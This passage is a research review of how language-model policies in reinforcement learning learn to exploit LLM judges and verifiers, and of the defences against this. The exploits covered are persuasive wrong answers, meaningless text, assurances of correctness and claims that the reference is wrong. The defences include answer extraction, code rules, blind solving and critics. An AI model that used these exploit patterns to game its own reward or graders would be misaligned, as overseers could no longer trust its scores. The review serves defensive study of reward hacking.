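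Wang found less transfer. Errors that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled Llama 3.2 3B, with h at 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. For errors that had fooled the larger Qwen judges, h ranged from 0.07 to 0.36. Zhou's result for Llama, 0.17, falls within that range, so the two studies roughly agree about that model. Zhou's stronger evidence of transfer comes from Gemma and the other Qwen models.

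In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained with reasoning judges produced outputs that also misled other judges.

### Verifiers that hold the reference

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with their hybrid verifier, whose language model had the reference answer. In one run, that model was a small verifier they had fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning had raised its recall on a fixed test from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

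After about 450 iterations, the reward from this verifier rose sharply. GPT-4o checked samples of the same policy's answers against the reference, and its reward did not rise and later fell steeply. The policy was mostly producing single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. At its best checkpoint, it averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the policy trained with the program alone and 57.3% for the one trained with the hybrid that used the verifier's untrained base model. These figures understate the damage because accuracy collapsed later in the run.

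The same happened on two other datasets. On a second mathematics set, the policy's best score was 55.5% with the fine-tuned verifier and 58.7% with the program alone. On general science questions, the policy scored 35.9% after training, down from 36.4%.

The meaningless text looks very different from the fluent errors in Zhou's and Wang's runs. But the fine-tuned verifier's prompt contained only the question, the reference and the extracted answer, not the rationale, so arguing well could not have raised a policy's reward. These runs therefore can't show that arguments are ineffective against a judge that has a reference.

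The untrained base model accepted empty symbols about 24% of the time on a fixed test, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this, and it is unclear why.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation for this. A policy can learn a response only if it sometimes writes that response and the judge then accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get the exposure of each pattern:

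exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × false-positive rate for the pattern

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against seven judges that compared its answers with a reference, and tracked 14 patterns that contain no real answer. Only 19 of the policy's 174,760 initial responses fit any of the patterns, and runs that started from this policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps. They therefore added the patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data, replacing about a quarter of the examples.

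Exploitation then appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. Every pattern that spread had an exposure of at least 1.92 accepted responses per step, or 0.75% of the 256 responses. In six further runs with only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, the pattern with the higher exposure again spread first in all six.

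With the same starting policies, the verifier that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned failed in all three runs on hard problems, and its base model failed in one. The base model accepted the relevant patterns less often, so their exposure was usually too low to cause a failure. The policy in the earlier study may have needed no planted examples because its training was larger in scale, with 8,192 responses per iteration. If it wrote such text as rarely as Lyu and colleagues' policy did, it would have produced about 400 examples in 450 iterations, compared with about eight in one of Lyu and colleagues' 300-step runs.

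Exploitation appeared only on hard problems. In Lyu and colleagues' version of GRPO, which divides by the sample standard deviation, a response gets an advantage of about 2.47 if it is the only one accepted in a group of eight, but about 0.54 if it is one of six accepted. An accepted non-answer therefore gets the largest advantage on questions the policy can't solve, where few other responses are accepted.

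A judge can also accept wrong answers throughout training without the policy learning to produce more of them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) rewarded programs for passing test suites known to miss some bugs. The missed bugs inflated the reward by about 8 points, but the rate of false acceptances did not grow over 400 steps, and accuracy on new problems ended only 0.2 points below that of a policy trained with stricter tests. The untrained models already wrote wrong programs that the weak suites accepted. Which wrong programs passed depended on the task, so passing one task's tests with a wrong program taught the policy nothing it could reuse on the next task.

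### Whether a reference changes the kind of exploit

Giving the judge a correct reference should at least change which exploit earns the policy the most reward. Without a reference, plausible wrong solutions are common and the judge often accepts them, so the policy is frequently rewarded for them from the start of training. A judge with a correct reference rejects most of these solutions, so the policy gains more from text that makes the judge's comparison with the reference fail.

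Other runs fit this account. Gupta and Joshi list an experiment by Li in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, and 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the verifier compared an agent's actions with known correct ones. An agent in training learned to insert code-like text that overwhelmed the verifier's LLM judge.

These runs don't show that a reference rules out persuasion. Lyu and colleagues counted a response as an exploit only if it fit one of their 14 patterns, which excluded any response with a boxed answer or real mathematical work, so they would not have counted a fluent argument for a wrong number. Some of the patterns that spread were closer to persuasion than to gibberish. In four of the six two-pattern runs, the first pattern to spread was either an assurance that the answer was correct or text in the form of an explanation, and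 neither contained an answer. The researchers had planted those patterns, but the judges rewarded them despite having the reference.

Ordinary wrong answers could also become a problem because there are so many of them. The policy initially got about 83% of the hard problems wrong, or roughly 213 of every 256 responses. If a judge with a reference accepted 2% of those wrong answers, it would make about four false acceptances per step, more than the 1.92 at which one of the planted patterns spread. Whether training amplified these errors would depend on what the accepted answers had in common. Scattered mistakes about whether an answer is equivalent to the reference would probably behave like the missed bugs in Zhang's study. If the judge instead accepted wrong answers because of a confident tone or a certain kind of explanation, the policy could reuse that feature on every question.

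A claim that the reference is mistaken would be reusable in this way, but a policy would have to make the claim before training could reward it. By the threshold above, a small policy would need to make it in nearly 1% of its responses, even if the judge always accepted it. Larger training runs give rare claims more chances to appear, and a model that detects it is being graded might make this one more often.

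Results with partial references are mixed, and in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) they depended on the judge. The judges in that paper held lists of criteria instead of a single answer. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, it rose much faster than the scores from a panel of stronger judges. On an outside medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the reward and the panel's scores stayed close together, and the policy was still improving at the end of training.

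None of these studies trains the same policy against the same judge with and without a reference answer while letting the judge read the rationale. Such a comparison would show whether fluent errors disappear, become rarer, or are replaced by empty outputs and complaints about the reference answer. It need not take much computing. In Wang's set-up, adding a judge for the smaller policy took between 2.5 and 4.4 hours on an A100 graphics processor, including all four runs.

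## Trials of defences

The simplest defence adds an instruction to the judge's prompt, such as a warning about persuasion. Stronger defences hide part of the candidate answer, break the comparison into small steps, or make the judge solve the problem before it considers the candidate answer. A developer can also add a second model that checks the answer for errors.

### Warnings and requests to reason

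Hwang and colleagues tried prompts meant to counter the persuasive sentences in their faulty mathematics solutions. Some reduced the sentences' effect, but a substantial part remained. Asking JUPE's judges to reason first did not remove the effect of explanations either. Zhou told a judge to recompute the answer independently and to reject the submitted answer when uncertain. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers that a policy had learned to write, compared with 89% under the ordinary prompt.

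None of those judges had a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* gave GPT-4o one and tested firmer instructions to follow it. The table shows RPAG, the percentage-point fall in accuracy when a swapped reference replaces the original. The first four columns show results for random swaps, one column per question set, and the last shows the average for plausible swaps over the same four sets.

| Prompt | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA | Plausible swaps |
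|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 13.6 |
| Firmer instructions | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 16.0 |
| Reasoning first | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 7.6 |
| Reasoning first, several attempts | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 | 5.7 |

Firmer instructions had almost no downside and narrowed the gap by 9 to 15 points with random swaps, but by less than 2 points with plausible ones. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict helped with plausible swaps but widened the gap on three of the four sets with random swaps.

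A judge that rejected every answer under the swapped references would have a gap of at most 50 points. GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 66.2 points, so it must have accepted true answers that contradicted the reference at least 32 points more often than false answers that matched it. Under the standard prompt, it had accepted about 14% of each. Reasoning therefore led the judge to grade by its own answer instead of rejecting nearly everything. If the reference were correct and the judge's own answer wrong, grading this way would produce false acceptances.

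Models trained to reason at length did better than a model that was only asked to. With random swaps, the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 1.9 points on PopQA and 3.8 on FreshQA, compared with 13.0 and 28.4 for the ordinary version. It was also more accurate when the reference was correct and the wrong answers were plausible, which is closer to normal grading, scoring 99.2% on SciQ compared with 91.7% for the ordinary version. Half of the candidates were wrong, so the thinking version accepted at most 1.6% of the wrong ones. But GPT-4o reached 99.1% without extra reasoning, and the smaller thinking model often accepted true answers that contradicted a swapped reference. The benefit seems to depend on the model as well as on the reasoning.

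Prompting a judge to reason may only add computation when the responses are ordinary. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 judges the reference and found that writing out reasoning before the verdict did not improve their accuracy.

Another instruction tells the judge to ignore the rationale. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used it for the model that labelled their data. Human graders disagreed with 80 of 3,212 sampled labels, and the researchers attributed 22% of these disagreements (about 18 labels, or 0.5% of the sample) to long responses whose intermediate steps or partial answers had led the model to the wrong label. The instruction therefore seems to work well on ordinary responses, but none of them was written to persuade, and the researchers did not run the same model without it.

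### Comparing only the final answers

A developer can also keep the rationale from the judge altogether. For the pictures problem, where the candidate gives 31 and the reference is 41, the procedure could work as follows:

1. An extractor, which may be a program or a model, reads the candidate without seeing the reference and returns its final answer, "31".
2. A program confirms that the returned text is short and appears in the candidate.
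3. A program compares 31 with 41 and finds no match.
4. A judge that sees only the question, the reference and "31" decides whether the two answers are equivalent, and returns "incorrect".

If the rationale claims that the key contains a misprint, the judge in the last step never reads the claim. The extractor reads it, but can return only a piece of text. To cause a false acceptance, the rationale would have to make the extractor return 41, and step 2 would reject that unless 41 also appeared in the candidate. The extractor shouldn't be given the reference, because it might then favour a number that matches it.

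The procedure can fail, for example, when a candidate gives two answers, such as 31 under one reading of the problem and 41 under another. An extractor that keeps only one may keep the right one by chance. It is safer to return both and treat the response as having no single answer.

Hedging is less of a problem. If the candidate writes that the total is probably 31, the extractor can drop "probably". Dropping it may prevent some errors, since hedged wording made several of EMBER's judges reject correct answers.

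The extractor may also pick the wrong text, for example by returning 28, the number of pictures that Quincy drew. This usually does no harm when the candidate answer is wrong, because 28 doesn't match the key either, but it causes a false rejection when the candidate answer is right. Some questions, such as requests for a proof, have no short answer to extract.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how often a fixed pattern fails to find the answer in a response. On open-form mathematics, it failed on about 20% of the responses from Qwen3 32B. On questions about a passage of text, it almost never failed for Gemma 3 27B, but the model's measured accuracy was still 28.7 points too low because the extracted answers were often too wordy for the matching rule. The comparison in the last step therefore has to be flexible even when extraction works.

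Forbidding the rationale is a poor defence because models need to write out their reasoning, even if the judge doesn't need to read it. Telling models to return only a final answer lowered their average accuracy on GSM8K from 73.6% to 43.1%.

Huang and colleagues' training runs showed that extraction also doesn't protect against empty answers, so a check for empty or malformed answers has to come before the judge.

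### Smaller judges and explicit rules

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built BERT-as-a-Judge, which replaces the language model with a 210-million-parameter encoder, a model that classifies text instead of writing it. The encoder receives the question, the reference and the whole response, including the rationale. They trained it on about a million responses that a larger model had labelled using the reference.

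| Task | Pattern matching | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Open-form mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% |

Training the encoder took about 20 hours of GPU time, and it gives a verdict in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop processor. It was about as accurate as language models up to 70 times its size. It also remained accurate when the researchers changed the answer format or the acceptance threshold, or tested it on models whose responses it had not seen in training.

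The encoder was not tested on persuasive text. Because it was trained only to compare answers, it may have learned to ignore rhetoric, but this is a guess, and it could equally have learned to associate some style of writing with correct answers. Overall accuracy can also hide how often a judge accepts wrong answers. On the 2024 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, the encoder scored 89.8%, but about 80% of the responses were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored about 80%.

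In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao and colleagues instead move as many decisions as possible into code. They ran a verifier on 5,000 labelled examples and had GPT-5.5 look for recurring errors and write a narrow rule for each kind. They added a rule only if it caused no new errors on a rerun of the examples. In use, the rules run first, and GPT-5.4-Mini decides the cases that no rule covers.

Across four benchmarks that give the verifier a reference answer, the complete system averaged 93.05% accuracy. GPT-5.4-Mini alone averaged 91.03% with the benchmarks' own prompts and 91.29% with the improved prompt, so most of the gain came from the code. The rules decided 2,665 of the 8,295 cases, which reduced calls to the model by 32%. All of these decisions agreed with the benchmark labels, and 149 of them avoided errors the model would have made.

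Flattery and argument have no effect on a fixed rule, and the rules correctly rejected 989 wrong answers before they reached the model. In one example used to build the system, the question is who created something, and the candidate answer describes a step-by-step search and then names the wrong person. A rule compares that name with the one in the reference answer and rejects the candidate.

The rules give no verdict when a response has conflicting final answers or no identifiable one, and the model then decides. These are probably the cases in which a rationale could influence the verdict most. The model was 89.6% accurate on the cases it decided, but the published evaluation does not vary how persuasive the responses are.

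### Checking a long reference claim by claim

An expert's reference may be a paragraph or a worked solution, with no single answer to extract. A judge can then divide the text into short claims and check them one at a time, which reduces the influence of a good overall impression. If the reference for the pictures problem were a worked solution, its claims would be that Peter drew 8 pictures, that Quincy drew 28 and that the total was 41. The candidate response matches the first two claims and contradicts the third. It would still pass under a rule that accepted any response matching most of the claims, so someone has to decide in advance which claims must match.

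*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four ways of judging an answer against a reference. The judge could evaluate the answer as a whole, list the answer's claims and check each against the reference, list the reference's claims and check whether the answer covers them, or do both checks. It then labelled the answer as supported, partly supported or unsupported. Each dataset had 400 items. The table gives accuracy for two of them.

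| Dataset and judge | Whole answer | Candidate's claims | Reference's claims | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| ASQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
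| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

The TruthfulQA results are more relevant to false acceptances because the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions that contradict the reference. Listing the candidate's claims made judges 1 to 6 points more accurate on these wrong answers than judging the answer as a whole, and it used slightly fewer tokens. The overall advantage was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for the other two.

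On ASQA, each faulty answer contains only half of the reference's answers, so it is incomplete rather than false. A judge can confirm every claim in such an answer without noticing what is missing, which explains why listing the candidate's claims did badly there. Listing the reference's claims did best and used 28–29% more tokens than judging the whole answer. But that method doesn't check anything the candidate adds, so it could miss a false conclusion in a response that covers the whole reference. Checking both the candidate's claims and the reference's should catch this. On ASQA, doing so was more accurate than judging the whole answer but less accurate than listing only the reference's claims, and it used 71–74% more tokens than judging the whole answer.

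The supported answers were exact copies of the reference, which made them unusually easy to accept. Zhang also labelled 60 ASQA items by hand to a looser standard of completeness. Under those labels, listing the candidate's claims worked better than judging the answer as a whole, so the best method depends on whether the grader is looking for false statements or omissions. Neither kind of faulty answer came with a rationale defending it.

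### Solving the problem before judging

Zhou's training runs showed that a policy can learn to write wrong answers that a judge without a reference accepts. The same paper tests a remedy called a de-anchored reward, which works as follows:

1. The judge receives the question without the candidate.
2. It solves the problem and commits to a final answer.
3. The system compares that answer with the candidate's final answer.
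4. The candidate earns the reward only if the two match exactly.

The judge never reads the candidate's reasoning, so the reasoning can't affect the verdict. A wrong candidate earns the reward only if the judge independently makes a mistake that leads to the same wrong answer. If s is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the candidate got wrong, then

FPR ≤ 1 − s

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts a ceiling of about 7% on its false-positive rate. On the full GSM8K test set, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, for a discriminability (d') of about 4.1, compared with 0.5 when the same model simply scored the trained policy's answers. The false-positive rate was well below the ceiling because two models that are both wrong often give different answers.

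When the method was used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The 95% upper limit on the true rate of accepting wrong answers is 1%. The reward prevented the exploit, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

This defence also works when the judge can see the candidate answer. In another test, the judge saw the candidate answer but had to write its own before comparing the two. This lowered the false-positive rate to 1.2%, from 72% under a prompt that only told the judge to recompute the answer. A judge told to recompute can apparently be swayed by the candidate answer. The bound can help detect this, because a judge that solves 93% of the problems but accepts 72% of wrong answers can't be comparing them with an answer it reached independently.

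The conditions in these experiments were favourable because the policy was right only about 20% of the time, so most of its wrong answers were to problems the judge could easily solve. When the policy and judge have similar ability, more of the policy's errors will be on questions the judge also gets wrong, and s will be lower. If both models misread a question in the same way, they may also reach the same wrong answer. Krumdick and colleagues found a related weakness in references that a judge wrote itself, which helped little on questions the judge couldn't answer.

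In Zhou's coding experiment, a judge picked the best of 16 programs. Requiring the judge to commit to its own solution first reduced the gap between its pass rate and the true one from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. But the gap rose from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which was too weak to solve most of the problems correctly itself.

The method also needs a final answer that a program can match, and a full solution takes more tokens than a quick verdict. In one set of runs, Zhou allowed 2,048 tokens for the independent solution and 256 for an ordinary verdict. Because a blind solution doesn't depend on the candidate, a judge could reuse it for every candidate for the same question, although a mistake in it would then affect them all.

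A judge that holds a correct reference has less need to solve the problem first, because the reference already provides an answer that doesn't depend on the candidate. Solving it first could even do harm. Once the judge has committed to its own answer, it may grade by that answer instead of the reference, as GPT-4o seems to have done when it reasoned about SciQ questions with swapped references.

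### Adding an opposing argument

Solving the problem first doesn't help a judge that can't solve it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a defence for such cases. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes an answer and argues for it. Another copy, the critic, then agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons. A weaker judge with no reference answer reads both and decides whether the proposer's answer is correct.

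They compared this with a version in which the proposer argues for its answer unopposed, which is similar to giving the judge a persuasive rationale. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers. The last column shows how often the judge checked the answer for itself in the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

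| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the answer, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
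| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections roughly unchanged. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, so it would have been a poor blind solver. The reduction in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt but remained statistically significant. In the last two pairings, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

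Elasky and colleagues say that success requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that treats the criticism as a claim to check. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, and differences in general ability could also account for the results.

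A critic doesn't completely free the judge from the proposer's influence. On the puzzles, most of the judges' errors came from adopting the proposer's framing. If the judge accepts a wrong rule that the proposer inferred, a grid that follows that rule will look correct.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the score, so a developer needs only one critique. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second proposer did not produce the same benefit, so the benefit depended on independent criticism.

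### Which trials combined persuasion with a reference

None of these trials combined a correct reference for the judge, wrong answers of varying persuasiveness, and a comparison of the judge's verdicts with and without the defence.

| Defence | Did the judge have a reference? | Wrong answers in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about persuasion | No | Faulty solutions with persuasive sentences |
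| Firmer instructions, models trained to reason | Yes, correct or swapped | Short answers with no added persuasion |
| BERT-as-a-Judge, *AutoVerifier* | Yes | Ordinary responses and test cases |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Yes | Misconceptions and incomplete answers |
| Solving before judging | No | Fluent errors that a policy had learned to write |
| A critic | No | Answers that the proposer argued for |

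Of the defences that haven't been tested directly, hiding the rationale has the strongest case, because text the judge never receives can't influence its verdict. It is unclear, however, how often the extractor makes mistakes when the text around the answer is misleading. Hiding the rationale also doesn't stop a judge from grading by its own answer instead of the reference. Judging by the swapped-reference tests, firmer instructions and models trained to reason may help with that.

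The other defences either still show the judge the rationale or help mainly when there is no reference, so their benefit to a judge that has one is harder to predict. An experimenter could measure it with the test design described earlier, by running the 26 versions of each item once with the full candidate and once with the defence in place, then comparing false acceptances and false rejections.
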